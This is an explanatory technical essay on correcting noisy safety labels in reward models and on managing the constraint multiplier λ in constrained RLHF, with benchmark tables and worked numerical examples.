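A single pair of error rates poorly describes labels that are mostly right on easy cases and often wrong on hard ones. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict, for each response, how likely a positive or negative label is to be wrong. The method uses these predictions to correct for the errors on average, and adjusts the network until the corrected labels match a small set of clean labels on similar responses.

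The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. If both error rates are 20% for some response, the loss for a positive label becomes

$$\tilde\ell_+ = 1.33\,\ell_+ - 0.33\,\ell_-,$$

where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the ordinary losses for a positive and a negative label. For a negative label, $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ trade places. A truly positive response gets a positive label 80% of the time and a negative one 20% of the time, and the corrected losses then average out to exactly $\ell_+$. This holds only if the estimated error rates are right.

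The researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, an ordinary reward model explained 65% of the variance in the clean test labels, and CleanRM explained 80%. A version with a single error rate for all responses and both directions of error explained 69%, so most of the gain came from estimating the rates separately.

They also used the reward models to train two language models, then scored those language models on three safety benchmarks, where a higher score means a safer model. TrainRef is the strongest competing method and also uses clean labels.

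| Language model | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| | TrainRef | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 |
| | CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| | TrainRef | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| | CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

This is unusually direct evidence that correcting safety labels makes the trained policy safer. The paper doesn't report how helpful the language models remained, so some of the gain could come from more refusals. The label flips were also artificial. Their probabilities depended on another reward model's score, and real annotators' errors may be harder to predict. The policies maximised a single reward, so the results don't show whether a constraint or a fixed penalty would benefit more. A constraint also depends on the average predicted cost being right, and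 a model can get that average wrong even if it explains more variance.

For comparisons between responses, *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates the chance that each pair has been flipped. It uses the length of the responses, how predictable they are to the language model, and how strongly the model prefers one to the other. If a pair has a flip probability of $\varepsilon$ and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of $p$, the loss is

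$$-\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)\big].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the pair has no effect on training. Above 0.5, training pushes the model towards the response that the annotator rejected.

One test used HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's HH data in which GPT-4 rewrote the preferred responses. With 40% of preferences flipped, a small model trained with ordinary DPO ranked 59% of clean test pairs correctly, while the flip-aware version ranked 99% correctly. A method that corrects every pair using the same flip rate ranked 57% correctly, slightly worse than no correction. On a different dataset with the same share of flips, the flip-aware method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to 79%.

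These gains would probably be smaller with real safety labels. The researchers generated the flips with a logistic model, the same kind of model that the method uses to find them, and the flips closely followed response length. An annotator who misses a subtle harm may leave no such pattern. The method may also reverse correct labels, because they can look like flips when annotators are right about an unusual kind of harm and the language model is confidently wrong.

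### Floors and caps on λ

The constrained design also needs protection against its own multiplier, λ, usually a cap that keeps false alarms from raising the penalty without limit. *LACONIC* (2026) caps λ in a method that limits the length of a language model's answers. The cap should be higher than any value of λ that might legitimately be needed. Wang, Miao and Zou derive a cap from the Slater margin and warn that a higher cap makes their method converge more slowly.

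On the $\sqrt{J}$ frontier with 5% false alarms, capping λ at 5 would have the same effect as a hinge penalty with a weight of 5, leaving true harm at 1.1% and the return at 0.105. A cap that is too low weakens the constraint. With 40% missed harms, λ needs to reach 3.23 to hold true harm at 6.7%, so a cap of 3 would let true harm rise to 7.7%.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* normalises the multipliers instead. In a video-game-like arena, the researchers gave an agent the impossible constraint of never touching the ground. The ordinary multiplier kept growing until training collapsed, while the normalised one stayed bounded. Normalising doesn't necessarily preserve much weight for the reward, though. If the objective is divided by $1+\lambda$, for example, the reward's share can still shrink towards zero as $\lambda$ grows.

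A floor on λ protects against missed harms. If the designer knows the right weight for clean labels and never lets λ fall below it, λ is at least as high as under either the plain constraint or the fixed penalty, so true harm is the lower of the two results. With 40% of harms missed, true harm is 6.7% on the $\sqrt{J}$ frontier, where the constraint is safer, and 5.2% on the $-1/J$ frontier, where the penalty is safer. A floor also helps Safe RLHF's multiplier, which recovers slowly once it has fallen close to zero. However, a floor cannot penalise a harm that labellers never record.

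Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) use both safeguards in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*. Raising their cap on λ from 5 to 30 made no difference because λ never reached 5, so a high cap may have no effect unless something goes wrong.

### Reading λ as a warning signal

The multiplier can reveal faulty labels. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) learns a separate multiplier for each state. A value of zero means that the constraint isn't restricting the policy in that state, a finite positive value means that the policy is right at the limit, and a value that grows forever means that no policy can meet the limit from that state. These values depend on the safety labels, so a surprising one is a reason to check the labels.

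| Reading | Possible label fault | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| λ stays at zero | Labels miss so much harm that the most rewarding policy appears to meet the limit | The limit is loose, the task rewards safe behaviour anyway, or the starting model was already safe |
| λ keeps climbing or stays at its cap | False alarms alone exceed the limit | The limit is too strict for any policy, the policy is still learning, the step size for λ is too small, or the cost model gives the policy no useful guidance |

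The multiplier λ can hit its cap or fall to zero even in a run that goes well. When Ji and colleagues trained a model using Safe RLHF-V with a cap on λ, λ hit the cap early, oscillated, and then fell to zero as training converged. An early peak is normal when the starting model is harmful, and λ can fall to zero once the model has learned to stay under the limit.

A normal value of λ is weak evidence that the labels are right. Suppose a robot trained on reward alone would take 60 unsafe steps per episode, and the limit is 25. If its sensor misses 60% of the unsafe steps, the measured cost is 24 and λ stays at zero. If the sensor misses 40%, the measured cost starts at 36, and λ rises until the measured cost falls to 25. The true cost is then about 42, but λ has settled at a positive value, as it would with a working sensor. That value may be too high or too low, depending on the shape of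 the frontier.

When λ looks suspicious, a small audit can often find the reason. If λ keeps climbing, people should check whether the flagged cases are real harms. Most will be if the limit is too strict, but with 5% false alarms and a true harm rate of 0.2%, about 96% of flags are false. If λ stays at zero, people should check cases labelled "safe". If 5% of the cases with that label are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

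A fixed weight gives no such warning. On the $\sqrt{J}$ frontier with 5% false alarms, the penalised policy has a measured harm rate of 9.2% and a true rate of 4.4%, but $w$ stays at 2.5 throughout. A designer who logs measured cost could still notice the high figure, but only by comparing it with a target that training doesn't use.
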